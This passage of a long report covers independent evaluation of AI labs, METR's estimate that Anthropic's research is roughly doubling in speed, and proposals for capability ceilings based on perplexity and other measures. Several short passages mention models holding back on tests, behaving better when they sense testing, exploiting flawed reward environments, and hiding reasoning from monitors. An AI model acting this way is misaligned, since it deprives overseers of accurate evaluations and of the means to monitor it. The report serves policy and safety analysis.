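Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private negotiations. As late as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, which cited two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed.

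A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Six METR staff now have the office space, equipment and system access that Anthropic had promised, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

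METR is at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. It is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

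Zvi Mowshowitz called the original pledge excellent but thinks it has "not entirely survived contact with reality". In his view, the companies are doing good things but have stopped short of employee-like access because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. The companies gave a similar reason in the negotiations, saying they feared that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. One proposed remedy, having company employees watch the evaluators at work, would make it harder for staff to speak freely. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked for private interviews with staff.

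### METR's study of Anthropic

The best-documented case of deep access is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The study was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme and began well before the pledge, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic carried by ETV Bharat. It is still the best indication of what embedded evaluators could find out and how much they could tell the public.

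METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. METR assigned about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what it received. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and its team met frequently with two Anthropic researchers. Anthropic withheld relevant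 information in a few cases because it considered the information too sensitive.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore analysed Anthropic's measurements without making its own. It could find mistakes in how the company interpreted its data, but it would have had more trouble spotting scores that were wrong to begin with.

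#### The estimate

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The calculation depends heavily on the earlier rate. If the made-up 10 points a year reflected an unusually slow stretch, and the normal pace was nearer 13, the ratio would fall to about 1.5. METR saw signs of this problem when it included models from all developers and its estimate dropped to 1.4. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

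The confidence interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how benchmark task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR based its overall judgement partly on other evidence, much of it confidential. It concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times that pace would not be surprising. It is less certain how far this applies to messier, open-ended work.

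Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer, unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. An outside tester could not have known this in October.

#### The cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress was at twice the old rate and AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR's estimate supports Amodei's view that AI is the main driver, but it is subjective, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure.

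Employees reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A person can finish individual tasks much faster while the company still waits for training runs, and many of the extra experiments may lead nowhere. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

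METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators long, deep access, since a team that left after a few weeks might have published a different answer.

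#### Disagreements

METR explained that a large acceleration would have been surprising because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends on adding computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the project's staff came to think the rate of progress had about doubled, but considerable uncertainty and disagreement remained. These passages appear in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a translation of the opening of the report.

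METR also listed reasons it could be wrong in either direction. It might have underweighted signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, or cases where the index understated real-world effects. In the other direction, it might have underweighted causes other than AI, the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's slow early growth.

METR and Anthropic differed over how to describe the extent to which AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR could compare this wording with the private version of the report, which public readers could not see. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one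 of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra went further and wrote that, on her reading of the evidence, Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders with enough access can therefore challenge a company's judgment about whether it has crossed its own thresholds, which they could not do for OpenAI's "critical" level in July.

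### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. The findings did depend on it. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

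METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed. The public version relies on the benchmark index partly because Anthropic allowed METR to discuss it. Mowshowitz suspects that the private evidence is stronger.

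METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Because outside scientists could not weigh the interpretations themselves or compare the evidence with other sources, the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

This falls short of evidence transparency, the standard Cotra had proposed six weeks earlier. She argues that other scientists may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would also let competitors copy each other's safety methods and let outsiders spot an evaluator who is incompetent or too friendly. She thinks the Hugging Face investigation got fairly close to this standard, despite OpenAI's redactions.

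Anthropic says the missing material was dangerous as well as valuable. McCandlish argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious argument, especially for anyone who wants the industry to slow down. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep the same facts secret, and readers can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

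The conflict will recur, because the facts that show how close a company is to recursive self-improvement are often the ones its rivals most want. Anthropic could avoid some of the problem by showing the full report to a body that does not compete with it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to ask for the report, by subpoena if necessary.

The October terms for METR's embedded team appear better as written, since they allow only narrow redactions and let METR object publicly. Even narrow redactions could still hide a good deal if the most important evidence is also the most secret.

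### Bank supervisors without a regulator

Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. He says supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it and threatens heavy fines. Without such force, he argues, the industry ends up controlling its monitors. He thinks the better comparison is with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

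He is right about the difference in power. A bank cannot refuse its supervisor access, whereas Anthropic granted access voluntarily and could withdraw it. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and lacks meaningful independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The Accord doesn't solve this problem, since it calls for independent evaluation without specifying how the reviews should work.

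The small size of METR's team also supports the critics. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he would treat their findings as the results of a pilot. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

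However, Karpf's claim that such monitoring doesn't work without the state is too strong. METR told the public in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and in November that the company might have crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic continued to give METR access. But Amodei had already been warning that AI research was accelerating, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A report that Anthropic had secretly broken a promise to pause would hurt the company far more, so it would be a harder test of whether METR could keep its access.

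#### Choosing, paying and dismissing evaluators

Developers choose who examines them, which gives them influence before any work begins, even if they make no threats. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting their report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings and said that their edits in response to OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

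METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than the Arthur Andersen comparison suggests. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It did the study of Anthropic on the same terms. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the criterion of financial independence more clearly than that of operational independence, because it cannot do this kind of work without the companies' permission.

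Accenture is a different sort of evaluator because it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it an interest in the industry's growth. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That could ease the staff shortage, but Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators.

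Refusing the companies' money creates another difficulty, because evaluators who earn much less than a company's staff may go easy on it in the hope of being hired. Karpf says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator who sits among its staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking that evaluators have, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation bears most directly on dismissal, but a promise from the company being evaluated is weaker than one that an outside party can enforce.

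An agreement between rivals also requires each company to know what the others are doing. One measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent any embedded evaluator from comparing two companies directly. Their reports would have to be similar enough for others to compare, but Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

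Developers could also inspect each other. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to do this, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A rival has the necessary expertise and a strong incentive to find faults. But rivals are also the people a company most wants to keep its secrets from, so mutual inspection is more likely to work for testing a finished model than for examining how the next one is trained.

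## What should a capability ceiling measure?

An embedded evaluator can check whether a company has delayed a training run by looking at its schedule. A capability ceiling is harder to check, because somebody first has to decide how capable a model is. If five companies promise not to build anything too capable, and each uses its own tests, each may believe it has kept the promise and suspect the others of breaking it. With a shared numerical measure, they could agree on whether a model is over the limit even if they disagree about how dangerous it is.

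The measure used for a capability ceiling should mean the same thing at every company and be hard to game. Developers should be able to measure it before they finish training, because staff can start using a finished model and spies can steal it. A model over the limit should also be more dangerous than one under it. No measure proposed so far does well on all four criteria.

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November would use perplexity as a main measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that a ceiling based on perplexity alone could stop the wrong models. Both published internal figures that AI companies normally keep secret.

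### How perplexity works

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To test the model, a developer takes text that it kept out of the training data and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the same information on another scale:

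loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. Pachocki's term "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

Suppose the test text is three tokens, "for i in", a common start to a line of code. The model gives "for" a probability of 25%, then "i" 50%, then "in" 80%.

loss = −(ln 0.25 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.8) ÷ 3 = (1.3863 + 0.6931 + 0.2231) ÷ 3 = 0.7675

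perplexity = e^0.7675 = 2.15

On average, the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. One that guessed at random among 100,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000 and a loss of about 11.5.

A lower loss means a better model, so a ceiling on capability is a minimum loss. Developers might agree, for example, not to train any model to a loss below 0.70.

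### Pachocki's case

Pachocki's essay for OpenAI gives the log-perplexity of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code and links each level to the abilities that appeared around it.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if the logarithm is natural | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
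| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki doesn't say whether he uses natural logarithms, which give a loss in units called nats, or logarithms to base 2, which give bits. The third column assumes natural logarithms because machine-learning software normally uses them. If the figures were in bits, GPT-4's perplexity would be 1.88. The order of the models is the same either way, but an agreement between companies would have to name the unit, because a loss of 0.70 nats equals 1.01 bits.

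His main argument is that surprising new abilities mostly come from better prediction. A test of a particular ability can only find what its designers thought to look for. Developers could use the loss as a warning that a model is likely to have new abilities before anyone knows what they are. For example, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics once the company upgraded to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

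Perplexity has also lasted longer than most benchmarks. Researchers have used it since before GPT-2, and it still separates the newest models. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their scores.

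A limit on the loss has the practical advantage that developers can measure the loss during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. A company could in principle stop when the loss reaches the agreed limit. The limit would also apply equally to improvements devised by people and those devised by AI, including the breakthroughs in training methods that Pachocki fears.

Pachocki doesn't say what the first limit should be, and there may not be much time to choose one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for its released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. At the faster rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in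 about four, between February and March 2027. At the old rate, it would need almost a year and a half to reach 0.70. A trend based on less than a year of data could easily change, but it suggests that a ceiling in this range would soon affect real training runs.

The causal link from loss to abilities is less certain. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but points out that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so any two measures of progress will tend to move together. He also notes that perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's products improved enormously.

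### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Pachocki concedes that companies test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their scores hard to compare. The choice of text matters even within one company. He says the ability to predict code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what OpenAI trained them on.

A model from one company can have a lower loss than a more capable model from another. Anthropic puts the loss of Claude 1, from March 2023, at 0.313, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply. That is less than half the loss of OpenAI's best model in November 2026, although Claude 1 is far weaker. Kaplan warns readers to compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves.

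Companies also split text into tokens differently, a problem Pachocki does not mention but several readers raised. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives vocabulary sizes of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3 and 100,000 for GPT-4. In the three-token example, the model gave the text a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%. If another model also gave it 10% but split it into two tokens, its loss per token would be 1.15 instead of 0.77. The two models predict the text equally well, but only the second would stay above a minimum loss of, say, 1.0.

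Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, suggested dividing by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens. "For i in" takes up eight bytes, so both models would score 0.42 bits per byte. This solves the token problem but not the choice of text. Microsoft solved both for one model by borrowing OpenAI's test set and using the same tokens as OpenAI. Its MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies can therefore compare models when they cooperate this closely, though Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case.

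The token problem may also affect OpenAI's own curve. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Text is never completely predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and small improvements near that floor would correspond to large gains in ability. If the floor on OpenAI's test text were 0.60 (a made-up figure), going from 0.99 to 0.97 would remove about 5% of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20%. If ceilings were spaced evenly by loss, each step would therefore allow a larger jump in capability than the last.

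### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit. His first objection, which Pachocki had conceded, is that perplexity misses gains from training a model to reason.

Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

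| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the score rose by 22 points. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 and o3 to work through problems at length. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

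Suppose the industry had set a capability ceiling that ruled out models with a loss below 0.89. It would have ruled out GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed o3, at 0.902, although o3 scored 12 points higher. To rule out o3, the threshold would have to be above 0.902, which is close to the loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4, released in 2023. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do "but not an upper bound". A model with a low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with a higher loss may be too.

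A defender of perplexity could answer that GPT-4.5 would probably have been stronger than o3 if it had been given the same kind of reinforcement learning. On this view, the ceiling limits what developers could later make out of a model. That is a reasonable limit, but it leaves developers free to get as much as they can out of models below the ceiling, and the table shows that this can be a lot. Kaplan's example is an argument against a ceiling on loss alone, but Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two disagree less than the headlines suggested.

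Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found a mismatch in the other direction. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching acceleration. Three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a longer output to solve a problem. Under this hypothesis, progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have varied in how much they rely on that skill and how much on lower loss. If the hypothesis is right, the same loss can correspond to different levels of capability, and a ceiling based on loss that was sensible one year could be far too strict or too lax the next.

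#### Making a model look worse

Companies usually game benchmarks to make their models look better. Under a ceiling, they would want their models to look worse on the measure without becoming less useful. Kaplan argues that this is easy to do when the measure is pretraining loss.

Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could change that schedule to leave the loss higher, then recover the benefit in later training. They could also add pretraining goals besides predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Or they could move next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the ceiling would not apply. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks all of this could happen without deliberate cheating. Once a limit depends on a number, companies have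 a reason to make technical choices that happen to keep the number within the limit.

Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making it worse. But to lower its score on a broad index of abilities, the company would have to weaken its product or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

The companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on when to measure the loss and letting embedded evaluators see the training settings. But the rules would need constant revision as methods change, and Pachocki himself says progress can blur the line between the stages of training.

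#### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan's remaining objection is that the ceiling could make models more dangerous. If companies cannot improve pretraining, they will probably do more reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper models. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever earns a reward, including cheating if the task is badly designed. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, or practice tasks with automatic rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

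Kaplan supports this with scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that had the same training after pretraining. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison doesn't directly test his claim, because none of the four was a small model with unusually heavy reinforcement learning.

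Pachocki worries more about strong pretraining. He expects the next models to be better at recognising tests and the main methods of auditing alignment to work less well on them. Kaplan accepts part of this. OpenAI has found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human and automated monitors less to read. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling, when asked, what its written reasoning showed. Kaplan replies that the models companies use as monitors can get stronger at the same rate. Neither company has published a comparison that shows which route is riskier.

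In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held back by a pretraining limit could use the time to find better ways to train. Alaga and Schuett similarly worry that capabilities could jump after a pause. A ceiling on loss does not prevent companies from learning more about training, because it limits only the models they train.

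### Other measures

Developers and regulators have several alternatives to perplexity, which do well on different tests.

| Measure | Comparable across companies | Hard to game | Available before training ends | Tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Only with the same test text and a correction for tokens | No | Yes | Partly, since it misses reinforcement learning |
| Training compute | Yes | Fairly, for a single run | Yes, even before training starts | Less and less |
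| Epoch Capabilities Index | If all use the same version | Fairly | No | Partly, through general ability |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | If all use the same tasks and conditions | Only with strong safeguards | Partly, on unfinished models | Yes, for the dangers tested |
| AI's share of AI research | Not yet | No | Yes | Yes, for recursive self-improvement |

#### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. An operation is much the same at every company, and developers can estimate the total before they start. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models.

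On 4 December Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had made up for using less computing. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above that level.

McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. It believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the change might cover more of its own models than theirs. But a lower threshold will help only temporarily if algorithms keep improving, and a ceiling on compute per run would favor the company with the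 best algorithms.

Another approach is to limit the total computing power a company uses to improve capabilities, including for experiments. This would affect algorithmic research, for which Kaplan says computing power is still perhaps the most important resource. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider what should count. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, which avoids disputes over classification but also restricts safety research. They propose exempting some safety and product work, and counting doubtful cases as capabilities work because companies will try to relabel what they do. Their scheme would slow research directly, but it limits the resources that go into AI progress without measuring how capable the resulting models are.

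#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI built this index on item response theory, a method that test designers use to compare students who have sat different exams. In a common version of the method, a model's expected result on a benchmark is

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the marks. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results together. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this makes it possible to score a model that has taken only some of the tests, and to add harder benchmarks as old ones wear out.

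The index reflects capability gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity misses. Epoch AI found that the best scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models trained without reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's capability scores are imprecise. It gives o3 a score of 147.06, with a 90% confidence interval from 145.34 to 148.51. At 14 points a year, that interval covers nearly three months of progress, about as long as some of the leads companies are competing for.

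The version of the index matters too. Anthropic's uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and *Epoch AI*, a companion to the reference page, warns that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic's version puts o3 at 149, so a ceiling of "148 on the index" would stop o3 under that version but allow it under the public one. Anthropic also tested its own models with their best internal settings but OpenAI's with publicly available settings. This may be fine for research, but rivals are unlikely to accept it as the basis for a limit, so an outside body would have to run the index.

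A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do much in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on benchmarks, including extrapolations from this index, greatly overestimate the length of the tasks AI can complete in real research. It relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where work is messier than any automatically graded test. A ceiling on the index could therefore take effect too early. For a safety limit, this is better than taking effect too late, but companies could fairly complain about the cost.

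The greatest drawback is that nobody can calculate the final score until the model has finished reinforcement learning. By then the company has spent the money and has a capable model. A ceiling on the index can keep that model out of use, but it cannot prevent the company from making it unless developers can predict the score reliably.

#### Tests of dangerous abilities

If the aim is to prevent biological attacks, it makes sense to measure how much a model helps with them. Companies already use such tests for their own safety thresholds, and a shared ceiling could apply the same tasks and pass marks to every company. This would leave harmless progress alone, whereas a ceiling on general ability would limit a model's medical research as well as its hacking.

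Capability tests cover only known dangers. For example, nobody had set a pass mark for 1,200 agents using an unapproved message board. A model may also score low because the testers didn't bring out everything it could do, or because it held back on purpose. Open Philanthropy warned in early 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that companies and governments expected. Since then, models have become more aware of being tested. A failed test can justify stopping a model, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

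#### AI's share of AI research

A ceiling could instead limit the share of a company's research that AI does, which is close to what Amodei fears most. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report this share, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. A company could track all of this continuously, without waiting for a model to finish training.

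But the share of research led by AI depends on what counts as leading. If a person suggests an experiment and Claude designs, runs and interprets it, somebody has to decide who led the work. A ceiling would give a company good reason to credit the person. Rivals also organise their research differently, so even honest figures might not be comparable.

Pachocki objects that an average can hide the contribution that matters. AI could do most of the routine coding without speeding up progress much, or do a small part of the research and discover a far better way to pretrain models. AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

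#### Combining measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures for models the public cannot use. He would combine this with the waiting period Amodei has suggested.

Several measures can cover each other's gaps if crossing any one limit is enough to stop a developer. In Kaplan's example, a rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 or an index score above 145 would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3 while allowing GPT-4o and o1. A company could still raise its model's loss artificially, but a strong model would then exceed the index limit. The drawback is that the rule stops GPT-4.5 even though it scored lower than o1. Each extra limit adds more such cases and gives companies another definition to argue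 about, so an agreement would probably work best with two or three measures that outsiders can run themselves.

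## What must a developer prove before going past a threshold?

A capability ceiling needs a condition for lifting it, or it is a ban. It also can't constrain companies if each one can lift it at will. Pachocki gave one example of a condition in his essay for OpenAI, a successor to today's methods of monitoring models. Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November rests on two principles: a limit on superintelligence relative to people, which can rise over time, and proof of adequate safeguards at each capability threshold.

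A developer could in principle meet the demand for safeguards through good engineering, but the limit relative to people would still apply. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman's reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control.

### Could people lose control of a perfectly aligned system?

Whether people who want to stay in charge can lose control to an aligned system depends on what "aligned" means. If it means faithfully doing what users intend, users can give control away without the system ever disobeying them. But if an aligned system must also protect people's ability to decide for themselves, any loss of control is a failure of alignment, and the argument no longer holds.

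Suppose a company's board asks an aligned AI for advice on every major decision. The advice is better than the directors' own judgement, so after a year they stop overruling it, and after two years they can no longer follow the reasons. They could still reject the advice, but they would have no grounds to, and a rival that acted without board review would move faster. Altman says companies have to account for this kind of competitive pressure and for both accidental and intentional transfers of control, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz also expects very strong pressure to hand over control once superintelligence exists, because every known alternative looks worse in some way, and he thinks opposing a handover is not a plan for avoiding one.

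People already depend on surgeons and engineers whose work they can't follow, and keep some control through second opinions, liability and the right to dismiss them. Competing AI systems could provide second opinions too, although systems trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes. A system's authority matters as much as its intelligence. A mediocre system that can move money or troops may be more dangerous to rely on than a brilliant one that only answers questions. Laws that reserve certain decisions for people would address that danger more directly than a limit on intelligence, but they don't stop a person from approving whatever the machine recommends.

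The argument shows that alignment isn't enough, but it doesn't show that intelligence is the best thing to limit. It also makes a limit set relative to people hard to lift, because if people can lose control of a perfectly aligned system, proof of alignment alone can't justify raising the limit. Developers would also have to show something about people, for example that people can still check the system's work and refuse its advice.

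### What the proposal leaves open

Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and wrote that "the details will matter a lot". OpenAI's post does not name the first level. It is also unclear which people AI is being compared with, since a model can be smarter than any one expert but less capable than an organisation of 10,000 people. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI considers most promising, compares models with each other, not with people. Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

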